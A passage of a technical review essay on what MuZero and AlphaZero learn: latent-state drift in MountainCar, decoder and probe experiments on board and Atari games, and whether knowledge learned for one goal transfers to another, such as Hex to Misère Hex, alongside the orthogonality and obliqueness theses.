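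Before training, nearly all the latent states lay in one small region. They spread out as MuZero learned, and by the end the grid of positions and velocities had become a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others. De Vries and colleagues conclude that MuZero largely recovers the car's true state, although the loss has no term for position or velocity. They trained no decoder for this agent, so only MuZero's ordinary loss shaped its states.

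The agent's latent state also had little spare capacity, because MuZero rescales each state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1. In a state of four numbers, that leaves only two free to vary, just enough for a position and a velocity.

In MuZero's latent space for MountainCar, the sheet of states is warped according to value. Two neighbouring points on the grid of positions and velocities can have very different values, because one car will reach the goal on its present swing and the other will fall just short and have to roll back. These points lie far apart in the latent space. De Vries and colleagues interpret this as MuZero grouping states that are easy to reach from each other, but it could equally be grouping states by value alone. They note that the two groupings coincide in MountainCar, which has one starting region and one goal.

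This is good evidence that MuZero can recover a whole state from reward, but not that it keeps more than it needs. Position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches the goal, so predicting values several steps ahead requires both. The result resembles the linear control theorem, in which predicting costs recovers the full state when everything in the state affects cost. MountainCar has no equivalent of the dead stone in Hex. One could add a meaningless number, such as the colour of the car, to the observation and check whether the latent state encodes it.

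### Why unrolled states drift away

De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful drive through the latent space in two ways. They encoded every real observation along the route with the representation network $h$. Separately, they encoded only the first observation and unrolled the dynamics network $g$ along the same actions. The two curves separated even though they describe the same drive, and the unrolled states occupied a completely different region of the latent space. This also happened repeatedly in other training runs.

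MuZero's loss allows unrolled states to differ from encoded ones, because it depends only on the predictions that unrolled states lead to and never compares the two kinds of state directly. The encoding of a later observation is used in training only as the starting point of a different example. Suppose the predictions don't depend on the second and third numbers of the state. The states (0.7, 0, 1, 0.2) and (0.7, 1, 0, 0.2) then lead to identical predictions. If $h$ produces one of them for a certain situation and $g$ produces the other, the loss is as low as if they had matched. The next application of $g$ has to start from $g$'s own version, but this isn't a problem because $g$ is trained extensively on its own outputs. As in linear control, a probe or decoder that works on encoded states may therefore fail on unrolled ones even if they contain the same information.

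To bring the two kinds of state together, de Vries and colleagues tried adding a term to the loss. One version penalises the distance between them,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h(o_{t+k}) - s_t^k\rVert^2$$

where $s_t^k$ is the state after $k$ unrolled steps and $o_{t+k}$ is the real observation at that point. They held the encoded states fixed in this term, so that it moves the unrolled states towards them and not the reverse. The other version trains a decoder to reconstruct the real observation from each unrolled state. Both versions kept the curves closer together, the distance penalty especially.

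Closer curves helped the agent only to a limited extent. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and every step earns a reward, ordinary MuZero succeeded about 75% of the time, and neither term consistently improved on that. In MountainCar, where the reward comes only at the goal, both terms made learning faster, but ordinary MuZero eventually performed just as well.

A further experiment suggests that unrolled states still contain what the agent needs to choose its actions, even after they drift. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their MountainCar agents, so that they received real observations only at fixed intervals and had to rely on unrolled states in between. All the agents, including ordinary MuZero, still solved the task with ten steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three.

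One agent, with four-number states and the distance penalty, still solved the task with 200 steps between observations, the length of a whole episode. It may not have needed an accurate internal map to do this, because nothing random happens in MountainCar after the start and an agent could succeed by following a fixed routine. The blindfold results also come from a single run of each agent.

### Decoded boards and screens

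A Go position needs far more than three dimensions, so plotting its latent state directly would show little. Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder on five games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Their networks had two or three residual blocks, compared with 16 in DeepMind's MuZero. They decoded latent states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 unrolled steps and compared the resulting images with what actually happened in the games.

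In Go, the decoder placed the stones correctly before any unrolling. In Gomoku, it added a few blurred stones in the wrong places, which Guei and colleagues attribute to the larger board. In both games, the decoded images stayed good for a few unrolled steps but were blurry by step 20.

The Atari pictures were worse, particularly for small moving objects. Even without unrolling, the ball was missing in Breakout and blurred in Pong, and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were indistinct. Unrolling made these problems worse and blurred the score display.

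Guei and colleagues also used PCA to follow the decoded pictures through entire games. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed close to the real game even when MuZero unrolled from the opening position. In the Atari games, the decoded pictures stayed close after five unrolled steps, the number used in training, but not when MuZero unrolled from the start.

They attribute the contrast to visual complexity, since a board is a much simpler image than a screen. How the game state changes probably matters too. In Gomoku, stones never move or leave the board, so the position after 20 moves is the starting position plus 20 stones, and the dynamics network only has to store the locations it received as input. In Breakout, the ball moves without any instruction from the player, so the network has to predict where it goes.

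The decoder also did worse on positions from the beginning of training, when the agent played almost at random. It showed blurred, misplaced stones in the board games and left out the ball in Pong. Such positions had become rare by the end of training. The states may lack information about unfamiliar positions, or they may contain it in a form that the decoder can't decode.

### Impossible positions and finished games

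Since MuZero's search doesn't have access to the rules below the root, it explores illegal moves. Guei and colleagues decoded the states in a Gomoku search tree into boards. The boards were clear for legal positions but blurred when the search had put a stone on an occupied point or continued after a player had won.

The values were much more reliable. In one line, Black had completed five in a row and the search continued until White had too, but the value still indicated a win for Black. To test this more widely, Guei and colleagues unrolled 500 games to 100 steps past their ends. The value remained accurate for about ten steps past the end, twice as many as MuZero unrolls in training, and then became less reliable.

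The blurred pictures are weak evidence that the latent state discards the board once the game is over and keeps only the winner. No real board exists for an illegal move or a move after the end, so the decoder had no correct picture to learn from. The latent state could still contain the stones in a form the decoder had never encountered. Discarding the board would make sense, though, because after the end of a game the value has to stay constant and nothing else about the position matters.

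MuZero's search regularly reaches states past the end of the game. Their share of the search tree grows as the game nears its end and as the number of simulations increases, because few legal moves are left to explore. If the agent's value estimates became wrong as soon as the game ended, it would misjudge many winning and losing moves.

### How search tolerates inaccurate states

MuZero plays well despite its inaccurate states partly because MCTS averages the values of states when choosing moves. Suppose the values of four states along a line are wrong by +0.3, −0.2, −0.3 and +0.1. The typical error is more than 0.2, but the average of the four values is wrong by only 0.025.

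Guei and colleagues measured this effect by comparing values from unrolled states with the same network's values for the real positions. They averaged over 1, 15 or 30 successive states. In the board games, 15 corresponds to the average depth of a search with 400 simulations, and 30 to one with more than 10,000. Averaging reduced the error considerably in Go. Gomoku showed a similar trend, with errors levelling off at about 0.2.

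Averaging made no difference in Pong, where the unrolled values were consistently too high or consistently too low. This kind of error needn't hurt the agent's play, because if the values of all moves are too high by the same amount, the best move still has the highest value.

Guei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of move $i$ and $\delta_{i,t}$ the error of the $t$-th estimate beyond it. After $n_i$ visits, the search's average is

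$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

MCTS still converges on the best move if the second term shrinks to zero as the search grows, so individual errors can be large as long as they cancel out.

Guei and colleagues assume, based on their measurements, that the errors cancel out. They measured along the moves of actual games, but a search also averages over many moves that nobody played, where the errors might be larger and mostly in one direction. Their comparison also treats the network's value for the real position as correct, so it can't detect mistakes that the encoded and unrolled states share.

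Results with larger searches fit the argument for board games but not for all Atari games. More simulations made the Go and Gomoku agents stronger, and the Pong agent played equally well with any number. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar decline in a set of control tasks, video games and puzzles. Using 625 simulations per move instead of the usual 10 to 50 lowered rewards by a median of 4.7 percentage points, possibly because errors had accumulated in the unrolled states.

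Strong play is poor evidence that MuZero's latent states represent the board accurately. An agent can choose good moves from states that are wrong in many details, provided that the resulting errors in its value estimates cancel out or affect all moves alike.

### Did the decoder change what it was meant to show?

The pictures tell us what MuZero's ordinary loss preserves only if the decoder had no influence on the latent states. Guei and colleagues trained everything together, using the joint loss

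$$L = L_\mu + \lambda_d L_d + \lambda_c L_c$$

where $L_\mu$ is MuZero's own loss, $L_d$ is the decoder's error over the current state and five unrolled ones, and $L_c$ is a consistency term that penalises differences between unrolled and encoded states. The weights $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_c$ were 1 and 0 in the board games, and 25 and 1 in the Atari games.

Training adjusts each parameter using its gradient, which measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the loss. Researchers can stop the decoder's gradients from reaching the rest of the model, but Guei and colleagues don't mention doing so. Without that step, the decoder's loss directly trains the representation and dynamics networks to produce states that contain the picture.

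Their other remarks suggest that this is what happened. When they gave the decoder a large weight, spikes in its error seriously harmed the agent's play, which would be hard to explain if the decoder had no effect on the states. They also suggest that their pictures of unrolled Atari states are sharper than those in an earlier study because they used a much higher decoder weight.

In Go, the decoder had to reconstruct all of MuZero's input, including the previous seven positions. That history mostly doesn't affect the game, except through the rule against repeating a position. The joint loss therefore rewarded the agent for storing some information it didn't need to win, so finding that information in the latent states doesn't show that MuZero would have kept it without the reward.

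Guei and colleagues found that the decoder had little effect on playing strength. Agents with the decoder were slightly stronger in Go and Gomoku, and stronger in some Atari games but weaker in others. But two agents can play equally well with quite different latent states, so the decoder may still have changed the states.

Varying the decoder's weight gives some idea of its influence. In Go, the decoded boards were clear at every weight from 0.1 to 2, but at weights below 1, misplaced stones appeared in a ko (a repeating capture). A ko can decide a game, so these errors involve information that winning requires.

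The effect was larger in Breakout:

| Decoder weight | Decoded screen | Average score, no consistency term | Average score, with consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly wrong | 350.90 | 384.12 |
| 15 | Mostly wrong | 351.47 | 382.47 |
| 25 | Much better | 330.61 | 358.90 |
| 35 | Much better | 367.12 | 359.39 |

The decoded screens of the two highest-scoring agents were mostly wrong. The differences in score show no clear trend and may be due to chance, but agents evidently don't need states that this decoder can turn into a good picture.

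The experiment can't show whether the states contain the Breakout screen only when a heavily weighted decoder forces them to, because reducing the weight also reduces the size of the decoder's own training steps. The pictures at low weights could be wrong because the decoder had not learned enough, even if the states contained everything it needed. Freezing each finished agent and training a new decoder on its states until it stopped improving could separate the two explanations. Guei and colleagues already had suitable agents, since they trained a version for each game without a decoder to compare playing strength.

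### Objects missing from the picture

Decoded images can also make a latent state seem to contain less than it does. The Breakout agent with a decoder weight of 25 averaged about 359 points, although its decoder couldn't show the ball. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. An agent can hardly reach 359 without responding to the ball, so its states must contain the ball's position or something equivalent, such as where the paddle needs to be.

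The ball is so small that a decoder can easily miss it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the ball covers two of the 9,216 pixels in a 96×96 image, leaving it out adds at most about 0.0002 to the average squared error. A decoder that minimises this average will learn the walls and bricks long before the ball. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, addressed the problem in their reconstruction loss by adding the worst pixel's error to the average.

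A probe that predicts the ball's coordinates would be a better test than a picture, because its score would depend only on the ball. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used such probes on IRIS and DIAMOND, two other learned models of Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could predict the positions of objects from both models' internal states, and shifting those states along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions accordingly. But unlike MuZero, both models learn to generate the game's screens, so their training directly encourages them to represent the ball.

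### Decoders that cannot influence the model

Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero, their MuZero successor with an added consistency term, both with and without that term. They then froze all of its parameters and trained decoders to reconstruct the screen. This avoids the main problem with the joint loss, because the decoders could not affect the states.

Without the consistency term, the decoder still reconstructed the current screen well. This is the most direct evidence that MuZero's kind of training leaves the visible scene in the encoded state, even though no loss term rewards keeping it. The encoder does compress the screen, since one colour image has 27,648 numbers and the latent state has 2,304.

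Successful reconstruction may not depend on training the encoder, though. Atari screens are simple and mostly static, so an encoder with random parameters might also preserve enough of the image for a decoder to reconstruct it. Ye and colleagues don't report a comparison with an untrained network.

Unrolled states gave a different result. Without the consistency term, the decoder couldn't reconstruct the screen from them at all, while with the term it could reconstruct the basic scene. Ye and colleagues suggest that the dynamics network's states had shifted away from the representation network's, which matches the drift in MountainCar. They describe the decoder as learning to reconstruct a screen from its encoded state, so it may never have trained on the shifted states, and its failure doesn't show that the information was gone.

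The agent without the consistency term was also much weaker. After only about two hours of game experience, its average score over 26 Atari games was 0.88 times the human level, compared with 1.94 for the full program. In Pong it lost slightly more points than it won, while the full program won nearly every point. It may therefore have failed to predict later screens partly because it had not yet learned the game, and longer training might have improved its unrolled states even without the consistency term.

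Anand and colleagues come closest to testing ordinary MuZero. They attached a decoder and blocked its gradients, so the decoder could learn from the latent states without changing them. They ran the test on Chaser and Climber, two games from Procgen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels. For comparison, they trained a second agent in which the decoder's gradients reached the model.

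In Chaser, the decoder could recover the player character's precise position from ordinary MuZero's current state, but not after five unrolled steps. With the agent trained with reconstruction, it could recover the position throughout. Since the method was the same apart from the blocked gradients, the decoder had probably trained on unrolled states in both agents. If so, drift is a less likely explanation here than in EfficientZero, and the information had probably become much harder to recover or had disappeared.

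The comparison also confirms that a jointly trained decoder can change what the states contain. Anand and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and showed only a few examples, so we can't infer from them how large the change usually is. But the comparison is a good reason not to treat Guei and colleagues' pictures as showing what ordinary MuZero's states contain, particularly after several unrolled steps.

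In Chaser, the model lost information that planning needs. A player has to know where its own character is to collect items and avoid enemies in a maze. Anand and colleagues found this loss surprising, because the argument for value equivalence is that a model can safely ignore whatever planning doesn't need. They suggest that in complicated environments, reward may provide too little information to learn even the parts of the environment that matter.

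The scores support that explanation in Climber but complicate it in Chaser. On new levels of Climber, reconstruction raised the median score from 0.42 to 0.76, where 1 is the maximum possible. In Chaser the median stayed at 0.24 even though the pictures had improved, so a state from which the screen is easier to reconstruct isn't necessarily better for planning. Two other added terms, which train the model to predict its own future latent states or to recognise the right ones among others, raised the Chaser score to 0.89.

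Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction term to MuZero's loss in five environments. The term trained the whole model, so the experiment can't show what MuZero would have stored without it, but it does show how storing more affects performance. Final performance hardly changed, and the agents began to improve sooner in four of the five environments. They therefore had enough capacity to represent the observation alongside what they needed for planning. If ordinary MuZero discards parts of the observation in these environments, limited capacity is probably not the reason.

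Results from other kinds of learned model are mixed. In *DINO-WM* (2024), a model that plans with features from a pre-trained image network, performance fell when the decoder's gradients reached the part that predicts the future. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), scenes became easier to reconstruct from the latent states during training, although training used no reconstruction loss. That model learns by predicting its future latent states, which gives it far more detailed feedback than MuZero's rewards and search results provide.

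These experiments test whether the latent state preserves the scene as a whole, and none isolates a detail that makes no difference to the game. The score display in Breakout would be a convenient test case, because the score adds almost nothing to what the remaining bricks show about how to keep playing. A decoder or probe trained on a frozen agent could test whether the digits can be recovered from the encoded state and how quickly that information is lost during unrolling, with an untrained agent as the baseline. In Go, the same method could test whether the state retains the position from seven turns earlier, as long as no ko or other repetition makes that position relevant.

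## Whether the learned knowledge can serve another goal

AlphaZero's layers encode piece locations, threats and some future moves, and MuZero's encoded states preserve much of the visible scene. Each program learned this while training for a single goal, but some of it might still be useful for another, such as losing as quickly as possible or playing for draws.

### Three forms of reuse

Measuring how far an agent's knowledge stays usable under a new goal (its goal–knowledge separability) requires a particular new goal and a particular amount of new training. Let $\theta_G$ be the parameters after training for goal $G$, and $\theta_0$ a set of random parameters. Let $S_{G'}(\theta, b)$ be how well the program plays for a new goal $G'$ if it starts from $\theta$ and spends an amount $b$ on training for $G'$. The advantage from the old training is then

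$$\Delta(b) = S_{G'}(\theta_G, b) - S_{G'}(\theta_0, b)$$

A positive $\Delta(b)$ means that the old training gives a head start. More demanding forms of reuse keep most of the network fixed.

| Form of reuse | What changes | What the network must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | The value and policy heads | Latent states from which simple heads can read who is winning, and how, under the new goal |
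| Search under a new reward | The reward | Dynamics that stay accurate along moves that serve the new goal, and unrolled states that show when the program has achieved it |
| Head start | Any parameter | Features that make training faster than it is from random parameters |

Search under a new reward applies only to MuZero, because AlphaZero has no learned dynamics. A network can also allow one form of reuse but not another. For example, states that hold the full board and nothing else contain all the information the new goal needs, but simple heads couldn't compute the new values from them.

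In misère Nim, for example, the player who takes the last counter loses. With three heaps of up to three counters, reversing the winning condition changes the winner in only eight of the 64 positions, those where no heap has more than one counter. Flipping the sign of an ordinary Nim network's value would therefore give the right winner in only those eight positions, while leaving the value unchanged would give the right winner in the other 56.

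The winning move also changes in the 24 positions where exactly one heap has more than one counter. From (3,1,0), for example, the winning move leaves (1,1,0) in ordinary Nim and (0,1,0) in misère Nim. These corrections can be worked out from a state that records the heap sizes, but not from one that records only who is winning.

### Possible agents and particular networks

Separability is easy to confuse with the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about which agents are possible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply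 that giving an agent a chosen goal would be easy.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. In the strong form, such an agent also involves no extra difficulty beyond that of computing how to pursue the goal.

Two chess networks, one trained to win and the other to lose, would be an example of the weak form even if nobody could turn one into the other. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a separate AlphaZero network was trained from scratch for each of several versions of chess, including one where players may capture their own pieces. AlphaZero's method can evidently learn many games, but these experiments don't test whether a network's knowledge of one game carries over to another.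 *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against a similar mistake, inferring that an unfriendly AI is likely because it is theoretically possible.

A program that completely separates its goal from its knowledge is easy to write. It searches every line of play to the end using the rules, and changing its goal means changing how it scores finished games. But it would be far too slow to play chess. AlphaZero is fast because its network has learned which positions tend to lead to wins, and that learning depends on what counts as a win. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues more generally that fully separating goals from intelligence is one end of a trade-off, and that it requires more computation because it gives up the savings from specialising in patterns that recur.

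### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024), a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, that all goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor argues that agents don't generally divide into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. Some parts of an agent are "oblique", meaning that they change as it becomes more intelligent but don't converge on a single answer.

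Taylor argues that an agent states its goals in terms of its own concepts, which change as it learns. Human desires developed long before physics, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to restate them in terms of particles and fields. Taylor also argues that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable in a complex world, so weak agents can't have neat, consistent utility functions, though agents come closer to having them as they become more capable.

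Taylor also argues that behaviour alone doesn't determine which part of an agent is belief and which is value. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, an umbrella is worth 4 in rain and 1 in sun, and going without is worth 0 in rain and 3 in sun. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected worth, 2.5 against 1.5. A second person thinks rain is twice as likely as sun but cares half as much about what happens in the rain. For that person the expected worths are about 1.67 and 1, so both people take the umbrella. They would also make the same choice between any other options, because doubling the odds of rain cancels out halving the worth of what happens in it.

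AlphaZero's value output mixes the two in a similar way. A value of 0 can mean a guaranteed draw or equal chances of winning and losing. In "armageddon" chess, a tie-break in which a draw counts as a win for Black, Black would value the guaranteed draw at 1 and the position with equal chances at 0. Nobody could recover this difference from the original value, although the latent state might contain it.

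One reader disagreed, arguing that the weak form survives because an arbitrarily intelligent agent should still be able to have any coherent goal stated in reasonably accurate concepts. Taylor had guessed, very roughly, that the angle between intelligence and values is 3 degrees, which is almost complete convergence, while this reader suspected 60. Another reader suggested that a general method for translating goals between sets of concepts may exist, and that the failure to find one so far is weak evidence against it. Taylor replied that any translation distorts the goal, since old and new theories in physics don't map neatly onto each other, and that choosing the least bad distortion seems more a matter of preference than of reason.

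A third reader asked why a goal has to be computationally tractable, when people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor answered that an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty, and the reader accepted that this was a point about understanding a goal.

Many of Taylor's arguments concern agents whose goals shift as they think. AlphaZero's goal stays fixed because the winning condition is part of the rules and the training code, which learning doesn't change. But Taylor's doubt that a trained system will divide neatly into knowledge and goal still applies to AlphaZero. Taylor presents the arguments as intuitive, not rigorous, and experiments can test whether a particular network divides this way.

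### The argument that the knowledge can't be re-aimed

For programs like AlphaZero, the case against separability runs as follows:

1. The result of the game is the only outside signal.
2. Training keeps what serves the result and drops the rest.
3. The network's knowledge is therefore shaped by the goal of winning.
4. Knowledge shaped by one goal can't serve another.

The result is the only outside signal about what to aim for, but the networks also receive other information about the game. AlphaZero receives the full board at every position, and the rules supply each position that follows. MuZero trains on sequences of moves that were actually played. A knight moves the same way whether checkmate wins or loses, so much of the information that reaches the network doesn't depend on the goal.

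The claim about what training keeps is wrong in both directions. The loss doesn't directly penalise unneeded information, and residual blocks copy it forward by default. Training also misses things that would serve the result, such as how to judge circular groups in Go. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) gives another example, from Chomp. In this game, players take turns biting rectangular pieces out of a chocolate bar, and whoever has to eat the poisoned corner square loses. On 9×9 and 10×10 bars, AlphaZero found a winning move every time there was one. On 9×10 and 10×11 bars, it made losing moves from winning positions early in the game, and it became consistently accurate only once little of the bar remained. (On a square bar, the first player can leave two equal arms and then copy the opponent, which is a much simpler rule to learn.)

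The goal a network is trained for shapes what it learns, but may not narrow it much. In a complex game like chess, predicting who wins can require knowing nearly the whole board. Moving one pawn from h7 to h6 can turn a losing queen sacrifice into a winning one, and almost any piece will matter in some continuation. The goal can still affect how the network arranges what it knows. MuZero's internal representation of MountainCar includes every position and velocity, but places states with different values farther apart.

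The final step doesn't follow, because different goals can depend on the same facts. In Misère Hex, a player who connects their two sides loses, so both players still need to know which stones connect. Bostrom makes the related point that agents with very different final goals often have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals.

The overlap is only partial, though. In Misère Hex, an empty dead cell is a safe place to play, because a stone there can't help complete a chain. Recognising dead cells does little to help a network win ordinary Hex, and Lovering and colleagues found that their agent represented them poorly. A network retrained for Misère Hex would have to learn more about them.

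A better argument against separability is that, in self-play, the network trained mostly on positions that arise when both players are trying to win. A chess program trying to lose would soon reach positions that rarely occurred in training, such as those where both sides keep offering their queens. Its internal states could describe the board badly in those positions even if they describe it correctly in ordinary games.

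### MuZero's model away from its own policy

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate MuZero's model is for ways of acting that differ from its own. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Atari Breakout. They then chose a sequence of $h$ actions, carried it out in the real environment and in the model, and compared the total discounted rewards:

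$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\right|$$

Here $r$ is the real reward and $u$ is the reward the model predicts. If the pole falls at the third step, the real rewards might be 1, 1 and 0. Ignoring the discount, a model that predicted 1, 1 and 1 would be wrong by 1.

For the policy MuZero itself was following, the model's error was close to zero over short sequences and grew with length, up to the number of steps MuZero unrolls in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). He et al. conclude that the model isn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that generated its training data.

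They next tested the model on every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. In all three, the model's error was larger on sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, perhaps because MuZero's choices became more predictable and it tried fewer of the possible sequences.

Many unlikely action sequences are ones that no sensible agent would choose, so He and colleagues ran a second test. They took models saved at different stages of training and used each one to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies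 to earn different rewards.

These errors limit what planning can achieve. In a further experiment, He and colleagues replaced the network's value estimates in the search with random play inside the model, so the results would depend on the model itself. They ran the search once guided by MuZero's policy and once as a "free search" that treated all actions as equally promising. For comparison, they ran the same searches with a perfect simulator.

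| Environment | Free search with the learned model | Search guided by MuZero's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far worse than with the simulator | Better than the policy alone, but gained less than with the simulator |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone, but gained less than with the simulator |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the policy alone |

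Random play is a hard test for the model because it leads to unfamiliar situations. But the simulator was tested the same way, so the gap between their results comes from the model's errors.

The policy also improves the search by keeping it where the model is reliable. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues compared the model's errors along the action sequences that the search explored with and without the policy's guidance. The guided search stayed closer to MuZero's usual actions, where the model's errors were smaller. He and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to compute values and policies, and less by helping the search find better plans.

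Jinke He and colleagues never changed the goal, but their results suggest that search would have difficulty with a new reward. A new goal usually calls for different actions, and the old policy steers the search away from them. Under MuZero's search rule, an untried move with a policy probability of 0.1% has an exploration bonus of only about 0.04 after 800 simulations, so the search could easily never examine it. Removing the policy lets the search consider such moves, but it then relies on the model where it is least accurate. Grimm and colleagues describe the same risk in theory. If the only optimal policy is missing from the set of policies that a model has to value correctly, planning with the model can return a worse one.

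How far this applies to chess or Go is uncertain. All three environments are single-player tasks with frequent rewards or short episodes, whereas chess and Go give no reward until the end of the game. The errors are also in predicted reward, and an unrolled state could still describe the situation correctly when the part of the network that predicts reward predicts the wrong reward from it. A new goal would need a new reward predictor anyway.

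### Hex with the winning condition reversed

The most direct test keeps the board and the legal moves and changes only who wins. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, did this with Hex and Misère Hex. They trained an AlphaZero-style network on each game for 20 hours, then had each network play the other game against the network trained on that game. Both sides used 800 search simulations per move.

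They also gave each moved network 20 more hours of training on its new game and repeated the match. In another version, they first reset the final layers before the value and policy outputs to random weights. In Diagonal Hex, also in the table, two stones connect when they are in a bridge position instead of when they touch.

| First game | New game (11×11) | Games won, no retraining | After retraining | After retraining, final layers reset |
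|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex | 0% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex | 0% | 45.3% | 41.0% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Misère Hex | 0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Diagonal Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex | 0% | 23.0% | Not reported |

The scores of zero before retraining are little evidence of what the network knows. A Hex network's value and policy heads favour connecting its two sides, which loses under Misère rules. With those heads, the network would still lose even if its middle layers contained everything there is to know about Misère Hex.

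After retraining, the 11×11 Hex network won nearly every game against a network that had also trained on Misère Hex for 20 hours but started from random parameters. Because this large advantage remained despite the reset, most of it must have come from the earlier layers. Something the network learned while training to connect its sides therefore also helped it avoid connecting them.

The network trained on Diagonal Hex had also practiced for 20 hours on an 11×11 board, yet it did worse at Misère Hex than a network starting from scratch. General practice at such games therefore doesn't explain the head start, which probably came from knowing which cells connect. The comparison isn't perfect, because draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex, so the Diagonal Hex network's value head had learned to predict different results.

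Training on Misère Hex gave no head start in ordinary Hex, which may be because the opponents were strong. If 20 hours are enough to learn ordinary Hex well on this board but not Misère Hex, earlier training has more room to help with Misère Hex. The same Misère network, retrained for Hex on a 13×13 board, won every game against the network originally trained on that board. But that opponent was weak enough to lose every game to the 11×11 Hex network even before the 11×11 network was retrained.

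Earlier training can also make a new goal harder to learn. The 19×19 Hex network won almost no games of Misère Hex after retraining, although when retrained for ordinary Hex on the 11×11 board, it did nearly as well as a fresh network (44.7%). Resetting the final layers didn't help, so the problem seems to be in the earlier layers too.

These percentages vary a lot between training runs. Soemers and colleagues repeated the Diagonal Hex transfers with an adjustment for network size. The adjustment should have changed nothing, because the networks for both games already had 222,464 parameters. The score in Misère Hex stayed close to 23.0%, but the score in ordinary 11×11 Hex rose from 6.3% to 42.3%. The head start in Misère Hex is too large and consistent to dismiss as variation between runs, but the smaller differences could easily be chance.

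Because retraining could change every parameter, the study tests whether earlier training gives a head start on the new goal, not whether the features already learned can serve that goal unchanged. To test the latter, someone could freeze the Hex network, train new heads on Misère Hex, and compare them with heads trained on a frozen random network. Jiao and colleagues did something similar with Maia-2. They retrained only its last layer to choose the best move, and this greatly improved its choices at low ratings. But Maia-2 had already learned to predict strong players' moves, so the new goal was close to one of its old ones.

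### What agents with many goals must know

Training for many goals might force an agent to learn about its environment in general. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. The agent in the theorem receives a goal as input, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal can have up to $n$ steps and can offer alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the highest that any agent could achieve.

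The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules can't change over time. Under these conditions, the agent's choices alone are enough to estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An agent that perfectly handles 51-step goals determines a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1, and one that perfectly handles 5,001-step goals determines it to within 0.01.

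The proof relies on bets. Suppose a jump succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent will attempt it ten times. The agent's goal is to make one of two statements true, "at most $r$ jumps succeed" or "more than $r$ jumps succeed", and its first action commits it to one of them. When $r$ is 6, a perfect agent picks "more than", because the probability of seven or more successes is about 65%. When $r$ is 7, it picks "at most", because the probability of seven or fewer is about 62%. The point where it switches shows that the jump succeeds about seven times in ten. Anyone who can set the agent's goals can repeat this for every action and every state.

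*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments that the agent only partly observes. It also shows that a smaller set of goals is enough.

The theorem doesn't cover AlphaZero or MuZero as trained for board games, because each has one goal and takes no goal as input, so nobody can offer either system the bets. Chess also fails the condition that every state be reachable from every other, since captured pieces never return, unless starting a new game counts as a move. And in self-play the opponent keeps improving, so the environment changes during training.

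An agent with only one goal can act perfectly and reveal almost nothing about its environment. For example, a robot in a corridor whose only goal is to reach the right-hand end eventually should always step right, whether each step succeeds 90% of the time or 10%. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for agents with many goals that all concern the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices determine nothing about the transition probabilities.

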